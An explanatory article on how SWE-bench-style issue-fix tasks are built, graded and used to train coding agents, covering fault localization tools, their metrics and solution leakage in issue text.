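# Bug-fixing skills and design skills in the training of coding agents

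## What an issue-fix task contains and how it is graded

A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results, repeating these steps until it submits its work. A program called the harness supplies the tools, runs the commands and manages how much of the earlier session stays in the model's input.

Companies and research groups train coding agents largely on issue-fix tasks, in which the agent gets an existing codebase, a report of a problem in it, and a request to fix the problem. People also ask agents for greenfield work, meaning software with no existing codebase. Before there is any code to fix, someone has to decide what the program should do, how its parts fit together and which libraries it uses. Whether training on fixes teaches agents to build new software depends a good deal on what the issue-fix tasks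 contain.

### The parts of a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the format that most later datasets follow. They drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. A GitHub user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an *issue*. A developer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. A merged pull request that closes an issue is thus a record of a problem together with a solution the maintainers accepted, and each record yields five things:

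- A repository snapshot, which is the whole codebase as it stood just before the developers' change. On average it holds about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, leaving tests aside.
- The issue text, 195 words on average. It excludes anything people wrote after the developers' first commit on the fix, a cutoff meant to keep the solution out.
- The gold patch, which is the change the developers made. A patch is a file that lists lines to add and lines to remove. The average gold patch touches 33 lines in 1.7 files, but a few huge ones pull that up, and the median is about 15 lines in a single function.
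- A prepared environment with the right Python version, the libraries the project needs and a working install command. Jimenez and colleagues put these together by hand, one for each release version of each project.
- Hidden tests, taken from the same pull request as the gold patch.

The agent works from the snapshot and the issue text. It never sees the gold patch or the hidden tests.

A test here is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and passes or fails depending on the result. Pull requests contain suitable tests because many projects require them. SymPy's *Writing tests*, the contributor guide for a Python algebra library, asks that every bug fix include a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, so that the bug cannot return unnoticed.

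Most pull requests do not become tasks. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched a test file. They then ran the tests with and without the gold patch, and dropped every candidate that failed to install or had no test that went from failing to passing.

The team also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduced. The name of a new function is usually arbitrary and the issue seldom states it, so even a skilled human could not guess what the tests would call. The rule is fair for a benchmark, but it matters for the comparison with greenfield work because it also excludes tasks in which the developers had designed a new interface and tested it directly.

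### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Running the tests before and after applying the gold patch sorts them into groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the snapshot and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the problem in the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass in both runs and catch patches that break something that used to work. The grader ignores tests that fail even with the gold patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically a single test checks whether the agent has fixed the reported problem.

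To grade the agent's patch, a program restores the snapshot, activates the environment and installs the project. It adds the hidden tests, then applies the patch, trying a simple formatting repair if the patch file is malformed. It then runs the tests and compares the results with the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The usual headline figure is the resolve rate, the share of tasks an agent resolves.

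The grade depends only on whether the tests pass. A passing patch gets the same score whether it is clumsy or elegant, and it may differ completely from the developers' own. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, not the project's full test suite.

### One task from start to finish

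Wang and colleagues' opening example is sympy-22714, a short task from SymPy. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but inside a block marked `evaluate(False)` it leaves them as written. The issue consists of a title and a few lines of code that create the two-dimensional point (1, 2) inside such a block. The program crashes with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted," even though neither coordinate is imaginary.

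An agent can search the repository for the error message and find the check that raises it, in the code that constructs points. For each coordinate `a`, the check calls `im(a)`, which returns the imaginary part, and raises the error if Python treats the result as true. A real number's imaginary part is zero, which Python treats as false. But with evaluation switched off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects a valid point.

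In their gold patch, SymPy's developers changed the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only when SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory, one of three issue-solving tools in the study, instead left the faulty condition alone and put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, so the check no longer runs when evaluation is off.

The hidden tests passed and the task counted as solved. Wang and colleagues then ran an additional test, which tries to build a point with a truly imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. With the gold patch the program refuses, as it should. With CodeStory's patch it creates the invalid point. The reported crash has gone, but so has a safeguard that the user never asked anyone to remove, and none of the grading tests covered that case. (How often graders accept wrong patches is a separate question, about the strength of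 the tests.)

### Scores since 2023

When SWE-bench appeared, the best result was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2. A keyword search picked out some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, so it was not an agent in the present sense. SWE-agent, a follow-up that let a model use tools, reached 12.47%, according to SWE-bench's site.

Later work focused on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers, who screened out tasks with unsuitable tests. The three tools that Wang and colleagues examined had resolve rates between 53.0% and 62.2% on it. These rates cannot be compared with the early ones because the subset leaves out many defective tasks.

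As of late 2026, high scores on Verified are little help in telling which of the strongest models is better. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, an undated leaderboard page, calls the benchmark mature and heavily exposed in public training data, and advises caution in comparing very high-scoring systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited the subset in February 2026, found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated it "Flawed" that September. The task format remains in use because training datasets adopted it.

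### Where training tasks come from

A few hundred tasks can be enough for a benchmark, but training needs thousands, each with runnable tests and an environment that installs correctly. The main public datasets differ in how their tasks were produced.

SWE-Gym takes real GitHub issues from Python projects and relies on manual curation to make them runnable. R2E-Gym starts from commits, the individual changes in a project's history, and has a model write issue text and tests where developers left none. According to *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), SWE-smith uses a program to plant bugs in a working repository until tests fail, and a model then writes an issue describing what broke. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, which was built by running three agents over 6 million pull requests from 5,200 repositories. One agent built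 the environment, one wrote tests and one wrote the problem statement, producing 100,000 tasks.

The Scale-SWE records on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contain the same parts as a SWE-bench task: a link to an environment image, the commit to start from, a problem statement, a patch and the two lists of tests. The changes are larger than in SWE-bench, and the median Scale-SWE patch modifies three files. Zhao and colleagues also treat new interfaces differently. If the tests call functions that do not yet exist, the problem statement has to specify them, so the task stays in the dataset and the agent is given the interface instead of having to design it.

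### Two ways to train on them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples. In the earliest version, Jimenez and colleagues gave a model the issue text and the relevant files and trained it to write the gold patch, which contains the developer's final fix but not the search that led to it. The resulting model, SWE-Llama, resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench.

Researchers now use trajectories instead. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and edits on one task. Usually a stronger model, the teacher, attempts the tasks, the researchers keep the attempts that pass the tests, and a smaller model learns to imitate them step by step. Zhao and colleagues collected 71,498 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 on 25,000 of their tasks and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's resolve rate on Verified rose from 22% to either 60% or 64% (the paper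 gives both figures).

Passing tests may matter less for this purpose than one would expect. Shen and colleagues did without them. They told a teacher model, in deliberately vague terms, that there was a problem near some randomly chosen function, and let it make a change, P₁. The teacher wrote this up as a pull request description, then started afresh and tried to reproduce the change from the description alone, which gave a second patch, P₂. The researchers scored the overlap as

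r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

that is, the share of the first patch's lines that turn up again in the second, and used this score to select trajectories. At the scales they tried, the degree of verification had minimal effect on how well the trained model performed. They conclude that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction and finding one's way around a codebase, even where the final patch is not fully correct. Their evaluation was SWE-bench Verified, so the finding concerns issue-fixing and may not carry over to other work.

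In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task itself, without a teacher. The grader runs the hidden tests, and the training algorithm makes the steps of successful attempts more likely in future. According to Shen and colleagues, a model trained this way is not limited by a teacher's ability, whereas a fine-tuned model rarely gets much better than its teacher. They also note that a model that is too weak at the start fails nearly every task and so has almost nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning is also expensive to run because every attempt during training needs a working environment.

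### What a greenfield request leaves open

Suppose a tennis club asks an agent for a website where members can book courts. The request comes with no snapshot and usually no test suite. The table compares the decisions in such a request with those in a typical issue-fix task.

| Decision | Issue-fix task | Greenfield request |
|---|---|---|
| What the software should do | Mostly settled by the issue text and existing behavior | Open |
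| Overall structure | Settled by the repository | Open |
| Functions and data formats that the parts share | Mostly settled by existing code | Open |
| Libraries, language version, build setup | Settled by the prepared environment | Open |
| How to divide the work, and in what order to do it | Seldom a problem, since most changes are small | Open |
| Where the fault lies and how to trigger it | Open | Comes up only once there is code |
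| What to write | Open, usually for a few lines | Open, for the entire program |
| How to check the result | Open to the agent, though hidden tests decide the score | Open |

The existing code already reflects many design decisions that the issue doesn't mention. In sympy-22714, an agent that reads the repository carefully can learn that points may not have imaginary coordinates, that a violation raises an error, and which code does the checking. For the booking site, no file specifies whether two members may hold the same court at once, so someone has to decide.

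Some issues ask for features rather than bug fixes. Of the labels developers had put on the SWE-bench issues, 442 mark bugs and 167 mark features or enhancements. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly include refactoring and performance work in the field. But they find that existing systems draw mainly on knowledge of the current code and of development tools, and that the use of design and architecture knowledge has been explored less. This is to be expected if the tasks seldom require design, although a survey of methods cannot establish the cause.

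### Given, exercised, rewarded

A decision is *given* if it comes already made with the task, *exercised* if the agent must make it, and *rewarded* if the agent must make it and a better decision raises the score. These terms are more precise than saying that a task "involves" a skill. Every SymPy task involves architecture in some sense, because SymPy has an architecture, but no agent working on sympy-22714 had to design one.

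In sympy-22714, the agent does not choose the Python version or libraries, because the environment comes with both installed. It does choose which code to change, and the grading rewards that choice, because a patch that edits something irrelevant and leaves the check on coordinates as it was fails the fail-to-pass test and scores zero. The agent also chooses how to repair the check, but the grading does not reward the better of the two patches above. CodeStory's tool produced a worse repair than SymPy's developers did and received the same score as the gold patch.

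These labels describe a task together with its grader. If the benchmark's maintainers added Wang and colleagues' extra test to the hidden tests, the choice between those two repairs would become a rewarded decision, even though the issue and the code had not changed.

What the agent learns also depends on the training method. In fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's whole trajectory, including decisions that made no difference to the tests, so it can pick up good or bad habits in decisions that are exercised but not graded. Reinforcement learning on test results alone does not consistently favor the better of two decisions that score alike. Neither method can teach much about a decision that is given, because the agent never makes that decision in any attempt.

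## How agents find the code to change

To fix a reported problem, an agent must first find the code to change, which is usually a few lines among thousands of files. Researchers call this fault localization and study it at the level of files, functions or lines.

### From the issue to an edit site

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a built-in check for mistakes in a project's data models. In the issue django-12858, a developer had given Django a sort order ending in `isnull`, a test for missing values. The check rejected the sort order for referring to a nonexistent field or lookup (error `models.E015`), but the same sort order worked when the developer ran the query. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) uses this issue to illustrate its localization tool, and the issue is simple enough to show the usual steps in finding the code to change.

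The agent first looks in the issue for words that probably also occur in the code. File and function names, error messages, and stack traces (lists of the calls in progress when a program crashed) are good clues. Here the error code is distinctive enough that a text search for it leads to `_check_ordering()` in `django/db/models/base.py`, and the agent reads that function.

The mistake behind an error is often outside the function that raises it, so the agent also follows calls from one function to the next. *SWE-Adept* (He and Roy, 2026) prompts its search agent to follow one chain of calls at a time, into whichever function looks most relevant, and to drop a chain once it is clearly unrelated. In the Django case the chain is short. The check calls `get_transform()`, which finds operations that convert a field's value. But `isnull` is a lookup, a kind of comparison, and Django finds lookups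 with `get_lookup()`, which the check never calls.

From this, the agent can hypothesize that the check is wrong and the query code is right. The developer's remark that the query works supports this hypothesis, and an agent that can run code can test it by running the check on a small model with such an ordering. The agent then has to choose where to edit. SHERLOC proposed lines 1750 and 1751 of `base.py`, which contain the condition that raises the error, and suggested that the condition should try both functions.

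Other issues leave more choice about where to make the change. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes django-11964, in which a field with a fixed set of choices returned a value of an unexpected type. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used agents, both reproduced the bug but tried to fix it in the wrong place. SWE-agent tried to change how Django stores the values when it builds the choice classes, and OpenHands added new code to the database fields and the query logic. A third agent, Prometheus, gathers a good deal of context from the repository before editing. It overrode the method that turns a choice into text and adjusted one conversion function, and only its patch passed.

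### Measuring localization

Researchers usually score localization against the gold patch. Write G for the set of places the gold patch changes and Pₖ for the first k places on a tool's ranked list. For one task,

recall@k = |Pₖ ∩ G| / |G|

which is the share of the gold places that appear among the tool's first k guesses. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Accuracy@k counts each task as simply right or wrong, and researchers disagree about what counts as right. For Tamoyan and colleagues, who use k = 1, a task is right if the top-ranked file is any one of the gold files. He and Roy require the first k guesses to include every place in the gold patch. The places can be files, functions or ranges of lines.

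Suppose a tennis club's booking program sometimes lets two members book the same court. The developers fixed this by changing line 42, in the function `overlaps` in `slots.py`, and lines 88–90, in the function `save_booking` in `bookings.py`. A localization tool makes three guesses, in this order:

1. `slots.py`, function `overlaps`, lines 50–58
2. `slots.py`, function `round_time`, lines 10–16
3. `bookings.py`, function `cancel_booking`, lines 120–131

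| Level | Accuracy@3, any gold place | Accuracy@3, all gold places | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Function | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool has found both files, one of the two functions and none of the lines. With k = 1, its file-level recall drops to one half. Its accuracy is 1 under the loose definition and 0 under the strict one, so two papers can report opposite accuracies for the same output. No tool could do better on these measures with a single guess.

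Tamoyan and colleagues measure how well tools find the right lines using coverage recall, the share of gold line ranges that lie entirely inside a predicted range. Because a tool could get high coverage recall by naming whole files, they also report tightness, the size of the gold range divided by the size of the predicted one. Line ranges also cover changes outside any function, such as imports. Several function-level studies drop 26 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark, because those tasks have no existing function or class for a tool to find.

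### Free search, ranked lists and code graphs

In free search, the agent has general tools for listing, searching and reading files, and it decides what to do next. SWE-agent and OpenHands work this way. The method needs no preparation, but a long search can fill the model's input with code unrelated to the issue.

Ranked retrieval uses the issue as a search query and ranks pieces of code by their similarity to it, without exploring the codebase step by step. Older scoring formulas such as BM25 count shared words and give rare words more weight. Newer systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Retrieval takes little compute, but it works less well when the user describes a symptom in words that the faulty code does not contain.

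In code graph search, a program first parses the repository and records the functions in each file and the calls between functions. The agent can then follow these links instead of searching for names. SWE-Adept's tools return only a short preview of each function as the agent follows the links. Once the agent has seen enough, it shortlists functions from the previews, reads their full code and ranks them.

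He and Roy compared the three approaches on Lite and on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes often span several files. The table gives accuracy by their strict definition, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Lite, files (k = 3) | Lite, functions (k = 5) | Pro, files (k = 3) | Pro, functions (k = 5) | Tokens per Pro task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed (embedding model) | 76.6% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 33.0% | – |
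| SWE-agent (free search) | 90.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 340,000 |
| LocAgent (code graph) | 93.5% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 57.3% | 450,000 |
| SWE-Adept (code graph) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 63.3% | 427,000 |

The embedding model does worst, especially at finding functions. Free search and graph search perform more similarly, and the choice of language model can matter more than the choice between them. With GPT-5.2 in place of Claude, SWE-Adept found all the right functions in 70.8% of Lite tasks, a smaller share than SWE-agent did with Claude. SWE-Adept's developers made this comparison and reran the competing systems themselves.

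He and Roy attribute much of their gain to keeping irrelevant code out of the model's input, but their ablation supports this only weakly. When the tools returned full code and the agent picked locations directly from it, function-level accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.2% on Lite and from 63.3% to 62.0% on Pro. Most of the advantage over SWE-agent must come from something else, perhaps the tool for following calls, which the agent used more than any other.

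Ranked retrieval improves greatly when a language model checks the list. *BLAgent* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) splits code at function and class boundaries and attaches the file path to each piece before computing embeddings. A model rewrites the issue as two queries, one naming likely functions and modules and the other describing the faulty behavior. An agent then scores the retrieved files from their outlines, and a final step rereads the most promising passages to set the order. On Lite, the right file came first in 78.6% of tasks with an open model and in 86.7% with a proprietary one, at about an eighteenth of LocAgent's cost. At least on this benchmark, an agent seldom needs to search the whole repository to find the right file.

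### A search model trained by reinforcement learning

The agents described so far use general-purpose models. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only to search. In each turn, the model can make up to eight parallel calls to search text, match file names or read files. After at most three such turns, it must return a list of files. The researchers added this list to the prompt of an OpenHands agent without changing that agent's model.

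The gold patch alone would be a poor training target, because fixing a bug often means reading files that one does not edit. The team therefore also went through 67,074 trajectories from earlier OpenHands runs and collected files that an agent had opened and then reasoned about. A second language model weeded out the irrelevant ones. CodeGrep's reward depends on precision P, the share of its listed files that are in the target set, and on recall R, the share of the target set that it lists:

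F = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. A list with no irrelevant files but only half the relevant ones scores 0.83, while a list with all the relevant files and an equal number of irrelevant ones scores 0.56. The researchers' reason is that an irrelevant file clutters the repair agent's input, whereas the agent can often find a missing file on its own.

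Earlier versions of CodeGrep were also rewarded for naming the right line ranges. The team dropped this reward because the repair agent could use only file paths, and because files taken from the old trajectories had no correct line ranges for comparison. Precision then rose from 0.589 to 0.677. The final model is trained to choose files and gets no reward for finding the right function within them.

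On the team's internal test set, the embedding model Jina reached a precision of 0.445 and BM25 reached 0.375. Jina's recall was 0.468, slightly higher than CodeGrep's 0.435. The repair agent resolved 25.8% of Verified without help and 27.0% with CodeGrep's lists, a difference of six tasks in 500. Jina's lists did not change the resolve rate, and BM25's lowered it by 0.6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that retrieval helps only above a certain level of precision. Three retrievers are too few to establish such a threshold, though it makes sense that an agent does worse when retrieval points it to the wrong code. The gain in resolve rate is also small, less than twice the 0.7-point run-to-run variation that others have reported for the same agent. The savings are clearer, as the agent used 19% fewer tokens with CodeGrep on the tasks it resolved.

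### SHERLOC and the value of a diagnosis

SHERLOC uses a reasoning model with no extra training. The model has four tools, which show a file, search the repository for text, list the directory tree and show which files import which. It has up to 20 turns and typically needs about five. It never runs the program. The software around it warns the model when it keeps repeating the same call and requires an answer when the turns run out. For each location, the model writes a finding with five parts: why this place is suspect, the root cause, an idea for a fix, what else depends on the code, and which tests the change would affect.

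With Qwen3-235B, SHERLOC reached a file-level accuracy@1 of 84.33% on Lite and a file-level recall@1 of 81.27% on Verified. Some of this success comes from issues that name the location or from the model's memory of well-known projects. The Verified figure is 13 points above that of ToolTrain, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to search repositories. SHERLOC stayed ahead even with a 30-billion-parameter model, at 75.07%. These results show that a good reasoning model with a few tools can do without such training, but not that the training is useless, since the underlying models differ. A version of the 30-billion-parameter model without reasoning reached only 10.2%, because 87% of its attempts produced no valid answer.

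Finding the lines is much harder than finding the file. On Verified, SHERLOC's predictions fully covered 41% of the gold line ranges.

Tamoyan and colleagues examined the 55 Verified tasks on which SHERLOC found none of the gold files. In 22, the model explored the right area, often opening the right file, but then named a different one. In another 15, it picked the wrong file in the right directory. Only one failure came from too little exploration. The model's main weakness was choosing among candidate files, which requires understanding the fault.

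Tamoyan and colleagues also found that repair agents used 48% of their turns before their first edit, across five models in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The claim that agents spend half their budget on locating faults is based on this figure, but the figure counts everything before the first edit, including reading existing tests and writing a script to reproduce the bug. The share is also smaller in tokens, averaging about a quarter according to the paper's cost figures. It ranges from 7% for MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent to 53% for Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same harness.

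The researchers then gave SHERLOC's locations and findings to these agents and ran all of Verified again. When they passed on every finding, the resolve rate rose by an average of 4.39 points across the ten pairings of model and harness. They also tried passing on only the findings that a judge model rated highly, but the judge had seen the gold patch, so nobody could use this filter on a new issue. Their reported average gain of 5.95 points takes the better of these two results for each pairing.

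Results varied widely around that average. Qwen3-Next-80B gained 10.6 points in SWE-agent and 11.8 in OpenHands, while Qwen3-Coder-480B hardly changed. MiniMax-M2.5, which was already good at finding the right file, lost 4 and 5 points. Giving agents bad advice, in the form of a finding from a different issue, lowered the resolve rate in nine of the ten pairings.

Tamoyan and colleagues attribute the gains to the weaker agents' poor ability to locate faults unaided. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, edited a gold file in only 56% of tasks, compared with 88% for SHERLOC's predictions. But in SWE-agent it edited an existing source file in only 305 of the 500 tasks, and in about 92% of those it edited a gold file. Most of its shortfall therefore came from runs in which it never made such an edit. In OpenHands, giving it SHERLOC's findings reduced the share of runs without a patch from 26.6% to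 16.2%, so part of the benefit may be that the agent starts editing sooner.

Besides locations, the findings include an explanation, a root cause and a solution idea. Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent had a resolve rate of 44.7% without help, 54.0% with the full findings, 51.2% with only the locations and solution idea, and 50.8% with only the locations, explanation and root cause. No run supplied the locations alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from knowing where the fault is and how much came from knowing what is wrong.

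### How far localization limits repair

Choosing the wrong file can make a repair fail. In django-10924, a user asks Django to let a file-path field accept a function that computes the path. Agentless, a repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps, chose `serializer.py` and changed how Django writes such values into its migration files, which did not fix the problem. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Agentless the correct file, it produced a working patch.

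Majgaonkar and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing patches by OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus with the gold patches. A patch matched at file level if it edited every file that the gold patch edits, even if it also made other edits. The same rule applied to functions and line ranges. The table gives the range across the three agents.

| Patch edits all the gold … | Lite, passed | Lite, failed | Verified, passed | Verified, failed |
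|---|---|---|---|---|
| files | 93.5–97.3% | 72.5–81.4% | 92.2–95.8% | 59.3–67.1% |
| functions | 21.3–33.5% | 18.0–27.2% | 27.9–31.9% | 13.8–16.1% |
| line ranges, give or take five lines | 12.0–17.6% | 5.4–11.6% | 14.7–20.9% | 2.4–6.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents find the right files in 72–81% of failed trajectories. That range holds for Lite, but on Verified it is 59–67%, so 33–41% of the failed patches there missed at least one gold file.

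On Verified, patches that edited all the gold files passed 63–76% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 14–28% for patches that missed one. Some of this difference must reflect difficulty, since tasks whose fixes span several files are harder to solve and also make it easier to miss a file. Even if missing a file caused every failure in which a file was missed, most failures would still have another cause.

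In pylint-6258, for example, the Python code checker Pylint ignored the user's list of files to skip when it searched directories recursively. All three agents worked out that the filtering came too late, but only OpenHands fixed the bug. SWE-agent's first change made Pylint skip every file, and the agent then got stuck because the method it was editing had no access to the user's settings. Prometheus reached its step limit while still reading about configuration options.

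He and Roy's experiments allow a more direct estimate because they test SWE-Adept's search and repair halves separately. Replacing SWE-agent's search with SWE-Adept's, while keeping SWE-agent's repair method, raised the resolve rate from 66.0% to 68.7% on Lite and from 39.5% to 41.5% on Pro. Function-level localization accuracy rose by 9.2 and 8.3 points, so roughly a quarter of that improvement carried over to the resolve rate. Replacing only the repair half raised the resolve rate more, by 3.0 points on Lite and 3.8 on Pro. The differences are small (2 points on the Pro sample is four tasks), but they agree with the other evidence.

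To approximate an upper limit on how much diagnosis can help, Tamoyan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the gold patch (the reference fix) for each task and had it write findings for the repair agents. With these findings, the agents resolved between 64.6% and 89.2% of SWE-bench Verified, far more than they did unaided. Better diagnosis could therefore still help a good deal, but even the best agent failed on about a tenth of the tasks, and the weakest failed on about a third.

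### When several edit sites would work

All these measures treat the gold patch as the right answer, but it is only one team's solution. In sympy-12236, SymPy gave a wrong result when dividing polynomials. The developers changed a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials. SWE-agent left that function alone and changed the division code, adding a check that compares the simplified result with the original and keeps the original number type if the two are not equal. Its patch passed, but a localization score would count it as a miss.

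How often this happens is uncertain. In the study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, at most a third of passing patches changed all the gold functions, which is surprisingly few given that the median gold patch sits in a single function. In He and Roy's tests, SWE-agent's search listed all the gold functions among its first five guesses in 79% of Lite tasks. Listing the right functions in five guesses is easier than changing them all in one edit, and He and Roy left out tasks with no existing function to find, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Differences in how the studies extract function names from patches may also contribute.

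An agent can also edit the right code and still produce a flawed patch. In sympy-22714, the CodeStory tool edited the same check that SymPy's developers repaired, but its patch removed a safeguard. File-level scores are still useful for comparing search tools, since more than nine in ten passing patches edit all the gold files. For functions and lines, a better test of a localizer is whether it helps a repair agent resolve more tasks.

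In training, issue-fix tasks give the same reward wherever an agent changes the code, as long as the tests pass. In pylint-6258, the developers noticed that a second function contained the same filtering logic, so they moved it into a helper that both could call. OpenHands changed only the one method and left the duplicate in place. Deciding where a piece of behavior belongs is a small design decision that comes up often in greenfield work, but the developers' better decision would earn no extra reward on this task.

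## When the issue text gives away the location or the fix

Sometimes an agent hardly has to search, because the bug report includes the corrected code, names the faulty file, or contains a stack trace that leads to it. The model may also have learned where things are in a well-known project during pre-training, the first stage of its training, on a huge collection of text and code.

A model that is given the fix in the issue text knows both where to edit and what to write, but one given only a file name still has to find exactly where to edit and work out the change. Memory of a repository comes from the model's training rather than from the task, so it makes Django easier to search but doesn't help with a company's private code.

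### An example of each

In sympy-16669, the issue description contains the exact code change that SymPy needed. An agent can solve the task by copying it.

In scikit-learn-10297, an issue from a machine learning library, a user passes the argument `store_cv_values` to the class `RidgeClassifierCV` and gets an unexpected-argument error. The user gives no file path, but a text search for the class name finds the file that defines it. The agent still has to work out how to support the argument.

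In django-11999, a developer writes a method called `get_FOO_display()` and Django overwrites it with its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave this task to an agent twice, once with the ordinary Django code and once with Django's files, classes and functions renamed. With the ordinary code, the agent went almost directly to `django/db/models/` and found the fault. With the renamed code, it searched much more widely, taking 217 actions instead of 37, and arrived at the same patch. The researchers had also renamed the method in the issue text, so the agent had an equivalent clue both times but could not use its familiarity with Django when the code was renamed.

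### Counting stated fixes

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) looked for solution leakage, where an issue or its discussion states the fix. The study examined SWE-agent running on GPT-4, whose published results listed 286 solved tasks on the full SWE-bench, of which test logs confirmed 251. Three of the researchers independently compared each confirmed patch with the gold patch and read the issue and its comments, then settled disagreements by discussion. In 82 cases, about a third, they found the solution clearly outlined in the issue or comments. In another 78, the patch was wrong, incomplete or changed unrelated code, but passed because the tests were weak.

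They then did the same for the two smaller subsets and recalculated the resolve rates without these suspicious fixes. The last row below excludes only the leaks.

| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks solved | 54 (18.0%) | 112 (22.4%) |
| Solved, with the fix leaked | 18 | 37 |
| Solved, with a wrong or incomplete patch | 8 | 25 |
| Resolve rate without either group | 9.33% | 10.0% |
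| Resolve rate without the leaked tasks only | 12.0% | 15.0% |

So leakage accounts for only part of the well-known drop from 18% to 9.33%, and weak tests account for the rest. On the full benchmark, the paper gives the corrected rate as 3.97% in one place and 5.49% in another. Judging by the arithmetic, the lower figure seems to count the 35 unconfirmed tasks as failures and the higher one as successes.

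The paper is also unclear about whether the 18 and 37 leaks were found among all issues or only among the solved ones. According to the text, the researchers reviewed every issue in both subsets, which would put leakage at 6% of Lite and 7.4% of Verified. But the paper's percentages, 33.33% and 33.04%, are shares of the solved tasks. *Agentless* (Xia et al., 2024) supports the second reading. It classified all 300 Lite issues by hand and found the exact patch in 4.3% of them and complete steps toward the solution in another 9.7%. Together these are 42 issues, more than twice as many as Aleithan and colleagues found. Roughly one Lite issue in seven therefore gives away its fix, and such issues make up about a third of the ones that SWE-agent solved.

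Aleithan and colleagues' recalculation counts every solved leaked task as a failure, which assumes the agent could not have solved any of them unaided. A fairer method is to drop the leaked tasks from the benchmark. If the 18 solved leaks are among the 42 that Xia and colleagues found, the agent solved 43% of the leaked tasks (18 of 42) and 14% of the rest (36 of 258). These figures are rough because the two teams may have defined leaks differently, but they suggest that leakage raised SWE-agent's score on Lite by about 4 points.

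Xia and colleagues tried a related correction. They removed issues that contain the exact patch, suggest a misleading solution or give too little information, which left 249 tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 18.0% to 16.87%, while the best system on the list, CodeStory Aide, rose from 43.0% to 45.8%. Scores changed little because the filter removed very hard tasks along with very easy ones. It also kept the 29 issues that describe the full solution in words.

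An agent may not have seen all of the leaked text. SWE-bench keeps issue comments in a field called `hints_text`, and Aleithan and colleagues say that models receive it with the issue description. Other accounts of the benchmark don't mention comments. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) lists the parts of a task as the issue description, the repository and the hidden tests, and Epoch AI says that in its own runs on Verified it gave the model a repository and a description of the issue. Aleithan and colleagues don't separate leaks in descriptions from leaks in comments, so SWE-agent may not have seen some of the leaks they counted. The 42 leaks that Xia and colleagues counted are all in the descriptions, which every agent sees.

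Aleithan and colleagues also built a new dataset, SWE-Bench+, from issues opened between November 2023 and August 2024, excluding any that stated a solution. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of these issues. Leakage cannot explain all of that fall, because the new issues also postdate the model's training data and may be harder in other ways.

### How often an issue names the place to edit

Xia and colleagues also recorded whether each Lite issue points to the code the developers changed. They counted an issue as giving the exact location if the user named it in words or it appeared in a stack trace. Otherwise, they checked whether the issue contained keywords an agent could search for.

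| Level | Exact location | Keywords only | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| Function | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Line | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The systems compared did best when the user named the location in words, next best with a stack trace, and worst with no clue.

An automatic count on Verified gives a similar figure for files. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, searched issues for file paths and import statements and found that 135 of the 500 (27%) contain the path of a file in the gold patch. The share was 26% both for newer issues from the same projects and for issues from seven other popular Python projects. Naming the file is therefore a normal part of bug reporting, not a defect peculiar to SWE-bench, and an agent that uses this clue is doing what a human developer would do.

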